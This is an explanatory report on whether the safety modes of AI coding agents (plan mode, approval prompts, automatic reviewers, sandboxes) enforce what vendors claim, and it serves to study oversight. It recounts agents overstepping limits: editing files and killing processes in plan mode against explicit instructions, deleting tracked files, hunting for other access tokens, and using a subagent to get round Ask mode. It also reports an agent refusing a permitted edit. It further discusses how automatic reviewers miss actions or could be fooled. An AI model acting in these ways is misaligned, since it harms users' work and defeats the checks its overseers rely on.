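# Do advertised safety modes in AI agent products enforce what they claim?

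## What is a safety mode, and what can enforce it?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run commands and call online services. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI do this on a developer's computer, where they can often run any command that the developer could type. Because these agents can delete a program as well as repair it, vendors ship them with safety modes, which are settings or features that the vendors present as limiting what the agent does without the user's consent. Common examples are plan-only modes, approval prompts and sandboxes. How much protection a mode gives depends largely on which part of the system applies it.

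### From request to action

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It passes the model's requests to the tools and can refuse a request.

Suppose a user types "clear out the old test files". The harness sends that sentence to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model can only produce text, so it cannot read or change files directly. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request to carry out one action, such as listing a folder's contents. The harness runs or refuses the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, one task can chain dozens of actions this way. If an action involves a database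 or a cloud service, the user's machine sends a request over the network with a password or access token, and the remote service carries out the action.

After a few such rounds, the agent proposes deleting a folder, tests/legacy. The tests that run before every release still load files from it, although its name suggests that nobody needs it.

### The main safety modes

In a plan-only mode the agent reads the project and proposes changes but does not make them. Barbaste and colleagues found such a mode in the products of all four model developers in their sample (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral). An approval prompt pauses a tool call until the user approves or rejects it. Many prompts also offer a "don't ask again" option, which saves an allow rule that lets matching calls run in future without a prompt. A deny rule blocks matching calls.

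An automatic reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic's is auto mode, the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions since Claude Code 2.1.283, and OpenAI's is Auto-review. A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. Deletion protection is an extra check on destructive commands. In Claude Code, for example, no allow rule can approve a command that removes the whole disk, the user's home directory or the entire project folder.

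Instructors at UT Austin teach students to ask two questions about any permission system: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask for permission? Sandboxes limit what the agent can touch, and permission prompts make it ask. A plan-only mode could do either, depending on how the vendor builds it. The vendor can tell the model not to edit, have the harness refuse edits, or do both, and users cannot tell which from the mode's name.

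### Where a limit can sit

The weakest place to set a limit is in an instruction to the model. A user might write "never delete a folder until you have checked that nothing uses it", either in the chat or in a rules file that the agent loads at the start of each session (usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md). This limit is advisory, meaning that it holds only if the model follows it. The model might disregard the instruction, or try to comply but get the facts wrong, for instance by searching in the wrong place and concluding that tests/legacy is unused. The limit can also fail when the harness compresses a long conversation into a summary, which Anthropic warns can lose instructions from early in the session.

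Written instructions do change what agents do. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study by KPMG Korea staff, tested a Codex-based agent on 40 maintenance tasks, with and without a list of which files it could edit and which it should leave alone. The list cut edits to unexpected files from 56 to 22. That is a large improvement, but 22 stray edits would be too many for an enforced limit. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,541 agent-made code changes against the projects' rules files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. Users can't easily tell which group a new instruction will fall into.

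An enforced limit comes from something other than the acting model, so it does not depend on that model's compliance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, October 2026), a small test by an independent researcher, shows the difference. One agent, OpenCode 1.19.3 with a DeepSeek model, sometimes attempted forbidden requests with or without a rules file. A filter with no model in it blocked all 11 of those requests.

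The nearest place to enforce a limit is a fixed check in the harness. Anthropic states that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while prompts and rules files only shape what the model tries. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode would prompt the user before deleting tests/legacy. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, it would delete the folder without a prompt, because the folder is inside the project and Claude Code approves ordinary removals there. The special deletion protection would not apply, because it covers only the project folder as a whole. A deny rule against the delete command would block the deletion even in the mode that skips prompts.

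A harness check fails when nobody has written the necessary rule, when the rule does not match the call, or when the harness has a bug. Claude Code compares a command rule with the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that the same program can run in forms the rule does not match. Anthropic says such a rule is therefore not a security boundary around the program. A security boundary is a limit whose failure the vendor accepts as a security flaw that it must fix, so a deny rule gives users weaker protection.

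A second model's judgement is more flexible than a text match because it can take into account what the user asked for. It is still an enforced limit in the sense used here, because the acting model does not make the decision, but it fails whenever the second model judges wrongly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Withholding these is meant to prevent the agent from persuading the reviewer and hostile text in a file from reaching it.

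With tests/legacy, that design could hide relevant evidence from the reviewer. If an earlier search had shown that the release tests load the folder, the reviewer would not see the result. It would see a request to clear out old test files, followed by a command that deletes a test folder. Anthropic's default policy does not settle whether to allow the deletion, because under it the reviewer should block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session but allow local file operations in the project. Anthropic's engineers examined the reviewer's misses and found that in most of them it had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who developed OpenAI's reviewer, write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that they do not expect this class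 of system to give deterministic guarantees.

The operating system can enforce a limit more reliably, because it checks whether the running process may write to that location and does not interpret the command. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, commands that Codex starts inherit the same restrictions, whatever program they run. But Codex's usual setting for local work lets the agent edit anything inside the workspace, including tests/legacy. The sandbox would therefore still let the agent delete that folder, though it would protect the user's photographs. A read-only setting would protect the folder too, but the agent could not edit files without asking.

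An operating-system limit fails if the permitted area is too wide, or if the sandbox is off or flawed. The sandbox may also cover only some of the agent's tools. IT staff at the University of Vermont point out that Claude Code's sandbox governs shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. Barbaste and colleagues found no sandbox in the July 2026 releases of Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode or OpenClaw, and an optional one in Claude Code.

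The last level of enforcement is the permissions of the account or database on which the agent acts. On a laptop these rarely help, because the agent normally runs as the user, who has the right to delete the folder. But if the test files are in a company's cloud storage and the agent's access token only permits reading, the storage service will block the deletion, even if the model, the harness and the sandbox all allowed it. This limit fails only if someone gave the token more rights than the task needs, or if the agent gets hold of a stronger one. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Mistakes at this level are also harder to reverse. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, but Anthropic notes that it cannot do the same for databases or other remote systems.

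### Four ways in which a user can be let down

Suppose that the user finds tests/legacy gone the next morning. The loss is the same however it happened, but what it shows about the safety mode varies a great deal. There are four possibilities:

1. The mode was on, it covered the action, and it failed.
2. The action lay outside what the mode covers.
3. The mode was off, or a setting overrode it.
4. The mode worked, and the user approved the action.

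In the simplest case, the mode itself failed. The user had chosen a plan-only mode in which the vendor promised that the harness would block edits, but the harness deleted the folder anyway. An automatic reviewer also fails if it examines the deletion and wrongly allows it, even if the vendor warned that the reviewer would sometimes make mistakes.

A safety mode can work as documented and still leave gaps in coverage. The sandbox that lets Codex edit the workspace did what OpenAI's documentation describes, and so did the deletion protection that covers a whole project but not its subfolders. Whether the user had fair warning is a separate question, because someone who reads only the words "deletion protection" on a settings page will expect more than someone who has read the list of protected locations.

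Overrides can be hard to notice. Claude Code normally blocks edits in plan mode until the user approves the plan. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions available, however, Claude Code doesn't enforce this block. The mode is still called plan mode, but its limit is only advisory, because the model is told to plan without editing and any edit it attempts will run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

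User approval means that a prompt appeared, showed the command accurately, and the user accepted it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But the prompt for tests/legacy would show only a delete command and the folder name, so a user could approve it without knowing that the release tests depend on the folder.

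Some incidents could go under two of the four headings. If a user clicked "don't ask again" last month and the agent now deletes something without asking, the user did approve something, but not this deletion, so it makes more sense to count the incident as an override by a setting. Whether an incident is a failure or a gap depends on what the vendor claimed for that version of the product at that date. An exception is a gap if the vendor had documented it and a failure if not. A bug report that leaves out the user's settings may not have enough information to place the incident under any heading.

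### Miss rate and false-block rate

An automatic reviewer will make some mistakes, so measuring how often it fails is more useful than asking whether it ever does. This requires two rates. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of actions the reviewer should block but allows. The false-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of actions it should allow but blocks. The example below uses invented numbers for a reviewer that examines 1,000 tool calls.

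| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be blocked | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Permitted | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The miss rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. The false-block rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because dangerous calls are rare, about three in four blocks are mistaken even at that rate, and that kind of friction leads people to switch a reviewer off. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a reviewer that allowed every call would get 98% right, while this one gets 94.8%.

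Lowering either the wrongful-block rate or the miss rate tends to raise the other. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reviewer on its own employees' sessions and published the results in March 2026. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding a slower second stage cut that to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on 52 real out-of-scope actions (actions beyond what the user had authorised) from 6.6% to 17%.

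A count of blocks isn't enough to calculate either rate. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 went to the automatic reviewer and 7 were refused. To get a miss rate, someone would have to check which of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have stopped. The other 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. With Codex's usual settings, the deletion of tests/legacy would be one of these unreviewed actions.

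## What do vendors say their safety modes do?

Vendors describe their safety modes in launch announcements, product documentation and security policies, which do not always match. They also change quickly. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked Anthropic's documentation in August and again on 12 November. In those twelve weeks Anthropic added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203. Anyone testing a claim therefore has to note its date first.

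Vendors make three kinds of claims about their safety modes. An absolute claim is that the agent cannot do something, or cannot do it without asking. A comparative claim is that a mode is safer than some alternative. A best-effort claim is only that a mode reduces risk.

### The main promises

The table's wording for Claude Code comes from the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Permission modes*, and its wording for Codex comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Auto-review*. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes its settings in *Run Modes*, also in a November version. GitHub documents Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. Replit hosts apps that its agent helps build, and documents what the agent can do to their databases. The security firm Mindgard quotes Google's documentation for Antigravity, Google's coding environment.

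| Product and mode | Promise | What applies the limit | Stated exceptions | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plan mode | Proposes changes without making them | Harness | Terminal sessions with bypass permissions available; some shell commands still run | Absolute |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks before most edits, commands and network use | Harness | Built-in read-only commands; anything the user's rules allow | Absolute |
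| Claude Code, auto mode | Blocks actions that exceed the request or seem driven by hostile content | Second model | "Does not guarantee safety" | Comparative and best-effort |
| Codex, read-only mode | Lets the user chat or plan without changes | Operating system | Edits and commands that receive approval | Absolute |
| Codex, usual local mode | Asks before editing outside the workspace or using the network | Operating system | Everything inside the workspace | Absolute |
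| Codex, destructive calls to outside tools | Always require approval | Approval policy | Tools that do not label themselves destructive | Absolute |
| Codex, Auto-review | Blocks data theft and seriously destructive actions | Second model | Skips whatever the sandbox already allows; can make mistakes | Comparative and best-effort |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Runs known-safe calls, sandboxes commands where possible, reviews the rest | Operating system and second model | Can wrongly allow or block a call | Comparative and best-effort |
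| Cursor, File-Deletion Protection | Prevents the agent from deleting files automatically | Not stated | Deletions that the user approves | Absolute |
| Copilot CLI, manual approval | Asks before using tools | Permission settings | Tools the user has already allowed | Absolute |
| Copilot CLI, denied tools | The model "cannot use that tool at all" | Permission settings | Denial overrides every allow setting | Absolute |
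| Antigravity, terminal auto-execution off | Never runs terminal commands automatically | Product setting | Commands on the user's allow list | Absolute |
| Replit, production database | The agent cannot modify it | Read-only copy, for reading live data | Structural changes when the user publishes | Absolute |

### Absolute claims

A tester can refute an absolute claim with a single counterexample from a version and settings that the claim covers, but has to show that none of the stated exceptions applies. Some of these exceptions are broad.

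Replit makes the plainest promise: "Agent is not able to modify the production database". This database holds the live data behind a published app. For most apps, the agent can view the data, but only through a read-only copy. The claim would be false if the agent deleted live rows during ordinary work. But when the user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, including deleted columns and tables. Replit says it flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The agent's work can still destroy live data if the user approves a change without understanding it.

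The promise also concerns the database that Replit manages, but an app can use an outside database instead. Replit tells users how to check for one. Some older apps that users had copied from other apps shared a database with the originals and with the published versions of both. These apps lacked the separation between development and live data that the promise depends on until Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026.

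OpenAI's Codex can call other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. OpenAI says that destructive calls always require approval when the tool is labeled as destructive. If the tool's maker left out that label, Codex could delete records without approval, and this would not contradict OpenAI's claim.

The meaning of "read-only" in Codex depends on whether approval prompts are on. OpenAI says that when they are off, Codex can only read files. When they are on, Codex can ask to make an edit, and the user can choose to have Auto-review answer such requests. By OpenAI's description, Codex could therefore change a file in read-only mode without a person approving the change.

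Cursor's documentation is unclear about whether deletion protection still applies in Run Everything mode. Cursor says that its protections can require approval even when a mode would otherwise run an action automatically, but it also says that Run Everything runs every call without checks.

Vendors use their strongest language for rules that forbid a tool or command. GitHub says that a denial in Copilot CLI takes precedence even when the user has allowed everything else. In September, Anthropic advised users who wanted "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule. But the guarantee covers only commands whose text matches the rule, and a user who wants to forbid a program altogether might expect more.

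Vendors can also add exceptions in later versions. In September Anthropic said that no mode would automatically approve a command to delete the most critical locations, such as the user's home directory. By November it had added an option that let users who bypass permissions turn off the approval prompt for these deletions. A user who still relied on the September claim could then have been wrong, even though it may have been true when Anthropic made it.

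### Safer than what?

To refute a vendor's claim that its safety mode is safer than an alternative, a tester would have to try the same dangerous actions with both and find that the advertised mode let more of them through. A single failure is not enough. The tester also has to know which alternative the vendor meant, and Anthropic has changed what it compares its mode with.

*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement of March 2026, presented auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks altogether and described the existing approval prompts as "a safe default". In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with the average user clicking through those prompts and reported that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure tested. The August claim is much stronger, since almost any working reviewer is safer than no checks.

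Anthropic ends the August announcement by cautioning that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommending that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice seems odd at first because it leaves the most serious decisions to people, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned from a research vendor, while auto mode caught 89%.

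A user who stops to examine one important change is probably more careful than a user on their fiftieth prompt, and a person can review an action in addition to the automatic reviewer. These points limit what Anthropic's comparison can support. The company has evidence that auto mode does better than users who approve prompts out of habit, but it has not claimed that auto mode does better than a careful reviewer.

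On 22 October Anthropic updated the same announcement to say that most Claude apps would start using auto mode by default the following week, and that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". That last sentence is unqualified, although the article below it reports that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic also noted that the article's data covers only Claude Code. It says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the announcement gives no comparable results for the other apps.

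Comparisons between vendors need even more care. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to test resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads are meant to divert it from the user's task. It tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. Anthropic announced that no attack had succeeded against its models in auto mode, while some had succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Further down in the announcement, Anthropic explains that the results measure the underlying models rather than each product's full set of safeguards. It adds in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the results.

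OpenAI and Cursor make looser comparisons. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues called OpenAI's Auto-review "a safer default" and compared it with frequent human approval and full access. They reported how many dangerous actions the reviewer stopped in tests, but not how many a human user would have stopped, so they have not shown that it is safer than human approval. OpenAI also still sends approval requests to users unless they choose otherwise, so Auto-review is not the default.

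Cursor calls its Auto-review the "safest useful setup for most people" but gives no test results alongside this claim. The word "useful" also makes the claim hard to test. A setup that asked about every action might be safer, but Cursor could reply that it was too disruptive to be useful.

### Claims that survive any single failure

To refute a best-effort claim, a tester has to show that the mode makes no difference or makes things worse. For example, they could run the same tasks with the mode on and off and find at least as many harmful actions with it on. A single incident proves very little, however serious, because the vendor has already said that the mode sometimes fails.

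All three vendors of automatic reviewers give such warnings. Cursor, for example, says that its reviewer can allow a call that the user would have blocked. These warnings are honest, but they don't include a miss rate, so users learn little from them about the size of the risk.

Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody should treat Auto-review as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

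Google uses the word "never" in its description of Antigravity's terminal setting, but it has also published a general disclaimer about the product. According to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025), Google's terms of use at launch stated that Antigravity "is known to have certain security limitations", with data theft and unauthorised code execution among the risks. The disclaimer makes it harder to know how much Google is willing to stand behind the setting, though "never" would still be false if the setting failed.

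### Which failures count as security flaws?

A vendor's bug-bounty policy helps show what the vendor will stand behind, because it sets out the flaws the vendor will pay outside researchers to report. Anthropic's policy, published on 7 May 2026, counts ways to bypass Claude Code's approval prompt for commands as vulnerabilities. Anthropic was working on a broad fix for these bypasses at the time, and warned that it would probably close reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them.

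Anthropic takes a different position on the mode that automatically accepts edits. In this mode, the agent can change any file in the project, and other software may then run a changed file. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and holds the user who turned on the mode responsible.

The policy mentions neither auto mode nor plan mode, and it excludes problems with model responses, such as jailbreaks. It is unclear whether a wrong approval by the automatic reviewer would qualify under the policy, because it is both a failed safeguard and a mistake in a model's response. Anthropic has since made this reviewer the default.

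Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. This helps users who read the documentation, but it also means Anthropic can resolve some reports by adding an exception to a claim without changing the product.

Anthropic has narrowed its claim about Claude Code's limit on writing outside the project folder. It once said that the limit created "a clear security boundary". By August 2026, Anthropic's *How we approach security* no longer had that phrase, but still said that Claude Code in Manual mode could not modify files in parent directories without explicit permission. Anthropic now says that the boundary "is a permission prompt", so a command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

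Google appears to treat unwanted command execution in Antigravity as a new flaw when the user has turned automatic execution off, and as a known limitation otherwise. In *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, ndevtk (2026) quotes Google's page of known Antigravity issues, where Google asks researchers to file a report if automatic terminal execution is off. Analytics Insight's *Google's Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* lists two problems that Google acknowledged on its bug-hunting site: data theft through manipulated content, and commands run under the agent's influence.

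Cursor disclaims more. Its *Agent Security* describes all Cursor run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". In 2025, Cursor also said it did not consider its list of pre-approved commands a security control. It invites researchers to report vulnerabilities by email but does not say whether a run mode's failure would count as one.

In July 2026, Cursor's guide to run modes also had a heading that read "Auto-review is not a security boundary". By November, Cursor had removed the heading but kept the warning about mistakes beneath it.

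Replit's promise is one of the firmest claims in the table, but Replit does not say in its database documentation whether it would treat a breach of that promise as a security flaw.

### How the defaults moved

Only the claims about the default mode apply to users who don't change it. In 2026, both Anthropic and Cursor made an automatic reviewer the default.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan |
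| 22 May | Cursor 3.5 stops offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode |
| 29 May | Cursor 3.6 makes Auto-review the recommended default |
| 10 July | Anthropic makes auto mode generally available in Claude Code |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week |
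| By 12 November | Auto mode is the default in Claude Code on every plan and cloud provider, from version 2.1.283 |

Anthropic recorded the July release in an update to its March announcement. The last change, in version 2.1.283, has no exact date. Soldani checked version 2.1.246 on 26 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, so version 2.1.283 came out between those dates. In September Claude Code still started in Manual mode on Enterprise plans and through outside cloud providers.

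Some sessions still start in Manual mode. Anthropic keeps it as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Scripts and other non-interactive runs have also started in Manual mode since version 2.1.302, and they deny any call that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval. Users who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch.

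Anthropic's advice changed along with the default. In March it recommended auto mode for isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage to the rest of the user's machine. By September its table of common setups listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence. Anthropic had tested and strengthened the reviewer by then, which may justify the change. But most of those tests compared auto mode with human approval, and a mode can outperform it and still benefit a great deal from isolation.

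In 2025, Cursor required approval for any terminal command by default. A later reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* describes commands running in a sandbox without prompts by default. Auto-review then added a second model for calls outside the sandbox. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, one June update both presented Auto-review as the default and described its controls as best-effort. But Cursor still says in *Agent Security* that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, which contradicts its description of Auto-review.

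Antigravity launched in November 2025 with a default that relies even more on the model. According to Dataconomy, the agent itself decides which actions need the user's approval. No separate reviewer checks that decision, so the limit is advisory.

These changes affect how easily users can check a vendor's claims. A Claude Code user in Manual mode can disprove the promise to ask before an edit by finding one edit that ran without a prompt and wasn't covered by an exception. To disprove the claim that auto mode is safer than the average user, they would need to run a controlled comparison of auto mode and a group of typical users on a set of dangerous actions.

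## Do plan-only modes keep agents from making changes?

Since August 2025, users of Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot CLI and Antigravity have reported that agents made changes in plan-only modes. Cursor staff explained that their product's mode depended largely on the model following an instruction. Claude Code now blocks the agent's editing tools during planning, but it has been less reliable at preventing changes made through shell commands.

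### How vendors can build one

The easiest way to implement a plan-only mode is with an advisory limit. When the user turns the mode on, the harness adds a reminder to the conversation that the agent should not edit files. The editing tools stay available, so the harness would treat a call to delete tests/legacy like any other tool call.

A vendor can also remove the editing tools. According to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, the Continue coding agent keeps only its read-only tools while planning and cannot edit files or run terminal commands. Blocking the terminal matters because shell commands can also delete folders. However, the agent can still use every connected MCP tool, and some of these change data.

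A vendor can also enforce a plan-only mode by leaving the tools in place and having the harness refuse any call that would change something. Salesforce's *Agentforce Vibes 4.3.0* (2026), a release note for the company's coding agent, says that plan mode blocks writes, deployments and shell commands that do more than read. The mode also stops the agent from starting sub-agents, which are extra agents that handle part of a task. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes similar limits and says that database queries can only read data. Refusing individual calls lets a vendor make exceptions, and many plan modes need at least one because the agent writes its plan to a file.

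### What Claude Code blocks

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) found that the agent still had its editing tools in plan mode and seemed to use the ordinary one to write its plan. Ronacher, a software developer who did not use the mode himself, had assumed that it made those tools read-only. Turning it on added a prompt that suggested a planning workflow and told the agent to edit nothing but the plan file, with reminders as the conversation went on. "There is no other enforcement from what I can tell," he wrote.

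Ronacher was right to hedge, because he studied the prompts and the available tools, which would not necessarily reveal a check that the harness runs only when the agent attempts an edit. He doesn't describe asking the agent to edit a file in plan mode as a test. He also habitually ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, and Anthropic now says plan mode does not block edits in some such sessions. If he examined one of those, his conclusion may have been correct for his set-up but wrong for most other people's.

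Even if plan mode consisted only of reminders, most users had a second protection. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that permission prompts worked the same way in plan mode as in the default mode, so an attempted edit should have triggered a prompt.

An earlier bug report, dated 8 August 2025 and republished by Johnson in *Critical Bug*, suggests that the harness did block some edits. In Claude Code 1.0.71 running Claude Opus 4.1, plan mode stopped the main agent from editing files directly, but a sub-agent created a roadmap document without any warning. The person who reported it could reproduce the failure every time. Johnson's copy shows no reply from Anthropic, and Anthropic's release notes for the next six weeks mention no fix.

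Anthropic fixed a more serious fault on 16 July 2026. Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (2026) explains that plan mode had been running shell commands that create or delete files without asking the user. A command to delete tests/legacy could have run without approval, and a tester who tried only the editing tools would have missed the problem. The same release made sub-agents inherit the main session's permission mode by default. That should prevent the failure from August 2025, though Anthropic may have fixed it earlier.

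Anthropic's wording about plan mode became firmer during 2026. In April, Anthropic said that Claude "does not edit your source code" in this mode, which describes how the model behaves. By September, it said that Claude Code "blocks edits until you approve a plan", which is a promise about the harness. In November, it narrowed the exception for bypassed permissions to interactive terminal sessions.

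Plan mode restricts shell commands less than that promise suggests. For a few versions after the July fix, Claude Code asked the user before running any shell command outside a fixed read-only list during planning, except in sessions with bypass permissions available. If auto mode is available, it now sends these commands to the automatic reviewer by default and runs those the reviewer approves. If the agent tried to delete tests/legacy with a shell command while planning, the deletion would then depend on a second model's approval. Users can restore the prompts by turning this setting off.

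Approving a plan can also permit more than the plan describes. The first option Anthropic lists on the approval screen switches the session to auto mode, where the agent can take any action the reviewer allows, even if the plan didn't mention it. Users can choose to approve each edit instead. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but pressing it on this screen approves the plan.

### The first reports from Cursor users

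Cursor says in *Plan Mode* that the agent creates plans "before writing any code" and that the user clicks to build when ready. A staff member was firmer in the forum thread *System is making changes in Plan mode*, saying that the agent should not write code before the user presses Build.

The earliest of these reports concern versions from November 2025. Matveenko used the 6 November version of Cursor's command-line agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and twice saw it start implementing corrections to a plan instead of only revising the plan. Its edits failed at first, so it looked for other ways to change the files. Cursor staff thought the agent had lost track of which mode it was in and suggested restarting the session.

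A week later, Cursor released version 2.0.77. In *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode*, a user of that version reported that Composer 1, Cursor's own model, had edited four files. Staff called this a bug and asked whether other models did the same. The user had seen it only with Composer 1 and said the others seemed to follow the prompt and only plan. But in *Plan gets executed even if I didn't ask for it*, another user of that version reported the same failure with Sonnet 4.5. Staff replied that the bug was known and the team was looking into it.

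In the next, larger failure, reported in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user of version 2.1.36 left their desk during planning and returned to find that the agent had carried out the unapproved plan and created about 50 files. Staff said they were already working on the problem and advised the user to commit often and plan on a separate branch. These steps would make the damage easier to undo but would not prevent it.

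### The case of 8 December 2025

In *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), a user of Cursor 2.1.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 describes asking the agent to deal with hung processes on a remote machine. The user says it deleted files, killed unrelated processes and damaged a git repository, which holds a project's files and their history, and that "most of this" happened in plan mode.

The user then told the agent to write an incident report and posted it. The table is based on that report, which starts earlier than the user's account, with a request for a new feature.

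| What the user wanted | What the agent did | Mode given for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Show a second machine's status on a dashboard | Added the feature | None |
| Find out why two test runs wrongly appeared to be in progress | Deleted folders that it took for stale copies, on both machines, removing about 70 files that git was tracking | None |
| Resolve the resulting git problems | Made commits that it failed to push, and started duplicate test processes | None |
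| Get everything ready, but "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" | Killed processes and tried to start others | Plan mode |
| Touch only the first machine | Killed running work on the second | None |

The deleted files on the first machine were restored from git. On the second, 69 files still appeared as deleted when the agent wrote its report. The agent had also stopped a test run there partway through, possibly losing that run's data.

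It is unclear from the report whether the deletions happened in plan mode. The report mentions plan mode only in connection with killing and starting processes. It adds that the constraint was visible "in every response", which would cover the deletions too, but its last line describes the session as "agent mode". If the agent deleted the folders before the user turned on plan mode, the mode still failed later in the session, but it was not in effect during the most destructive step.

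The agent-written report is also better evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it. The agent could draw on the conversation to list the commands it had run, but nobody had tested its plausible explanation that its eagerness to help led to the damage.

Cursor staff called the case "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" before they had the evidence to check whether plan mode had failed. They asked for the request IDs, a screenshot and confirmation that the screen had shown plan mode at the time. The user did not answer in the thread, which closed automatically 22 days later.

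### Reports from later versions

In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a user of version 2.2.23 reported that Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly edited files in Plan mode, and another reply described the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash. Staff called it a serious issue that varied by model and recommended Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, which they said worked more reliably in Plan mode.

Later reports involved Claude models in Cursor 2.2.43, which was built four days after version 2.2.23. In *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, the user art_m reported letting Opus 4.5 edit code, then switching back to plan mode after a crash. The agent still edited another file and ran a build. In *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the models staff had recommended, edited a script and committed the changes.

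The user who made that report posted *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed* the same day. The user begins the post by saying that the agent had edited a production file. But according to the agent-written account below it, the edit failed because the agent had no administrator password, and the user cancelled an attempt to install packages. The user later reported a week of heavy use without a recurrence.

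The problem persisted into 2026. In *Plan mode makes code changes in addition to adjusting the plan*, cs19 reported that Gemini 3 Flash changed code after a plan revision in version 2.4.21, from January 2026. In February, a user of version 2.5.20 and Composer 1.5 described the same pattern in *Plan mode triggers code changes*. Staff said it affected different models and set-ups, and advised starting a fresh chat and using phrases such as "update the plan to include X". The user tried both without success, and staff conceded that the workarounds don't always help.

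In March, Baumgarten told Composer 1.5 in Cursor 2.6.11 "let's use it" about a heading for the plan, and the agent carried out the whole plan (*Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*). Pineiro reported the same problem with Claude 4.6 Opus in version 2.6.19 (*Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*). In *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, staff suggested that Panos add a rules file, which is another advisory workaround.

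### Where Cursor's limit sat

The advice from staff suggests that Cursor's limit was mostly advisory, since how well it held depended on the model, the length of the conversation and the phrasing of the user's last message. A check in the harness would refuse an edit regardless of these factors.

In *Plan mode*, a January 2026 thread about version 2.3.41, a staff member confirmed that Plan mode "has all tools enabled". Whether the agent planned or acted therefore depended on how the model interpreted the user's messages, "not strict logic", they wrote. They recommended Ask mode, in which the agent has only search tools. However, Ask mode may not have fully prevented agents from acting either. In *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, a user reported having to intervene to stop an agent from running commands in that mode.

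A limit that depends on interpretation can also be too strict. In *Plan mode cannot edit plan files (.plan.md) even though it’s supposed to*, the agent refused to update the plan it had just written, saying it could not modify files in Plan mode. It made the change once the user switched to Agent mode.

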